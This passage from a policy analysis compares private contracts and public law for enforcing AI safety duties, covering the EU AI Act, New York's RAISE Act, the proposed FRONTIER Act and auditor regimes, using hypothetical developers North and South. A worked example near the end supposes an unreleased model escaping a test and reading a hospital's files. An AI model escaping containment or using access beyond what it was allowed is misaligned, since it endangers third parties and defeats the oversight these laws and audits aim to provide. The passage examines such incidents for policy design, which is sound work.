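- It can make a developer's own commitments to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

If North offered during such talks to give outside testers 20 working days with every model, the Commission might be able to make that offer an enforceable duty that North could no longer drop by editing its website.

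The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, North could be fined up to €600 million, many times what it would gain by launching 12 working days early. Before fining North, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and a chance to respond. North can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

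South has no right to make the Commission act. Under the Act, companies that build products on someone else's model have a formal right to complain, so South would have that right only if it built products on North's model. Independent scientific advisers can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

The Commission has hired the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory to develop standard tests of hacking ability and assess models on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. ITPro suggests this could lead to compulsory audits before release. That would be a large step, since the Act currently lets developers release general-purpose models without official approval. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December 2026, and no fine under them is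 publicly known.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by that date, publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so a company that operates in both states will probably follow New York's deadline.

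New York has also started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. The programme has no right to see unreleased models, so it can study only what companies make public. This puts it in a worse position to test models before release than South was with North's late release candidate.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). By September, the office of Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was counting it as a frontier safety law, along with California's and New York's (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

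The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without a new federal statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Until a court or Congress overrides the state laws, developers should assume they have to obey them.

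### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system with deadlines, outside reviewers and emergency powers. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put an under secretary of commerce in charge and impose heavier duties on larger developers.

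| Duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | One year after the bill becomes law | $1 million per day |
| Hire an auditor to check compliance with the framework | First audit within the same year, then annually | $1 million per day |
| Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per day |
| Answer a licensed verifier's recommendations (largest developers only) | 14 days | $1 million per day |
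| Obey an emergency order | Set in the order | $10 million per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The bill's daily penalties would give North a reason to file an overdue report sooner, whereas under SB 53 a late report and a very late report could both cost $1 million. The bill also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face.

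The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed private reviewer, called an "independent verification organization". The reviewer would assess their models at least every six months, including models that only employees use. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The reviewer would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The developer would have to report to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

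The bill's text clearly punishes a developer that doesn't answer, but whether it punishes one that answers "nothing" is much less clear. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for private verification, praised the bill but asked for more government powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also wants both a duty to fix failures and channels for reporting them to people outside the company.

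The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could act at once and promptly give the developer that chance afterwards. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed on new findings. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

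South could never get an order like this from a court by itself, and it would not have to risk $60 million in security. But North's failure to provide the safeguards-off version would hardly prove an imminent catastrophe. The emergency power is for dangers that someone has already found, and North prevented South from looking for them.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. That ban has no delayed start, but the federal frameworks could take a year to arrive. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI audits, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

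On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not accepted her changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, when sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed. OpenAI has backed the bill, but a lawmaker and a privacy advocate at a Washington event on 1 December both doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

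### Statutes that rely on private auditors

California lawmakers have also considered a larger role for private reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report their misconduct. Neither bill seems to have become law. The two recently enacted AI laws that Bonta named in his October statement were both about children's chatbots or toys, though he may not have meant the list to be complete.

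SB 813's defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but when a certificate is mistaken, it shifts some of the loss to the injured person. AB 1405 would have helped North and South more with their existing problem of choosing an auditor, because they could have picked one from a public register.

One practical argument for private reviewers is that governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more. Fathom also argues that competing reviewers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can amend a statute, and that the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails. Under the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer would risk its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This would give reviewers a good reason to report weaknesses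 in writing.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the Washington event that the state's lawmakers were trying to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payments that depend on an audit's results. But North could still hire a different auditor next year, which would put pressure on its current auditor to please it. A government office could remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors at random and having the developer pay a fixed fee.

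Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures. His objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. There is no accepted method for calculating this. Auditing whether North followed its own framework is much easier, because the auditor can compare a written promise with a log.

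Licensed verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. To win, a victim would need unusually strong evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few insurers or auditors would accept this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection is reasonable. But with this much protection, the public would depend almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke a licence.

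### One late warning by both routes

Suppose one of North's unreleased models escapes a test on 1 March 2027 and reads files on a hospital's server. Nobody is hurt. North's security team understands that same day what happened, but North doesn't tell South until 22 March. The contract requires notice within three working days, by 4 March, so the notice is 12 working days late.

Under the contract, South asks the auditor to compare the notice with North's incident log. The auditor can confirm the delay within two working days and publish a short statement. South can claim any loss it can prove, but it may have lost nothing. The hospital has no rights under the contract and may not learn about the break-in unless North or South tells it.

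North's legal duty to report depends on each law's definitions. California's deadline would have been 16 March, but the event may not count as a critical safety incident because it caused no death or injury. New York's 72-hour deadline would apply only if the event met that state's definition. The EU's AI Act mostly does not cover testing before a model reaches the market. If the FRONTIER Act were in force as introduced, North would have had until 4 March to report, and its 18 days of delay could cost it up to $18 million.

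An attorney general could also investigate whether North had misled the public about how well it contained its tests. The hospital could complain to the state and cooperate with the investigation, but it could not decide whether the state sued. If the state won, a judge could order North to change its testing, which would also protect other hospitals.

Private and public enforcement can help each other. The auditor's comparison would save an investigator weeks of argument about what North knew and when. The contract should therefore let the auditor give its findings to a public authority without North's permission, and keep only technical details confidential.

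### What each route does better

| | Private agreement | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | South, or an outsider named in the contract | Anyone can send a tip, but officials usually decide whether to act |
| Power to compel evidence | Whatever access the contract grants, and more once a case begins | Subpoenas or formal requests before trial, which companies may resist |
| Speed | Hours or days for suspension and the auditor's findings | Usually months or years; days for an emergency order, where the law allows one |
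| Expertise | High, because the testers build similar models | Uneven, and often hired from outside |
| Size of penalty | Proven losses or a reasonable agreed sum | From $1 million per violation in California to 3% of turnover in the EU |
| Protection of outsiders | Indirect | A main purpose, though fines usually go to the government |
| Appeal | Very limited after arbitration | Review by independent courts |
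| Flexibility | The parties can amend it in a day | Lawmakers or regulators may need years |

The best argument for private enforcement is that North and South can agree on things no current statute requires, such as 10 working days of access to a version with its safeguards off, and can change the terms when models change. They can also act before release, whereas most of the laws above concern reports, statements or harm. South's engineers already know what a suspicious result looks like. California's Attorney General, by contrast, planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025)). That is sensible, but it leaves a small team facing some of the richest companies in the world.

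Public enforcement is stronger than private enforcement when North has the most to gain from breaking the agreement. North can withdraw from a contract or an industry body, but it can escape a law only by leaving the market. A statute also binds developers that would never sign with South, so companies that wait for tests don't have to lose customers to one that refuses to wait. A European fine can be large enough to make an early launch unprofitable, while the damages South could win almost never are.

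Officials, however, have their own interests. A state attorney general who wants higher office may pursue a well-known company over a more dangerous one, and a government that depends on AI investment may prefer not to investigate. Schruers warned that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. That would reduce conflicts between state rules, but it still would not give South a right to see North's next model.
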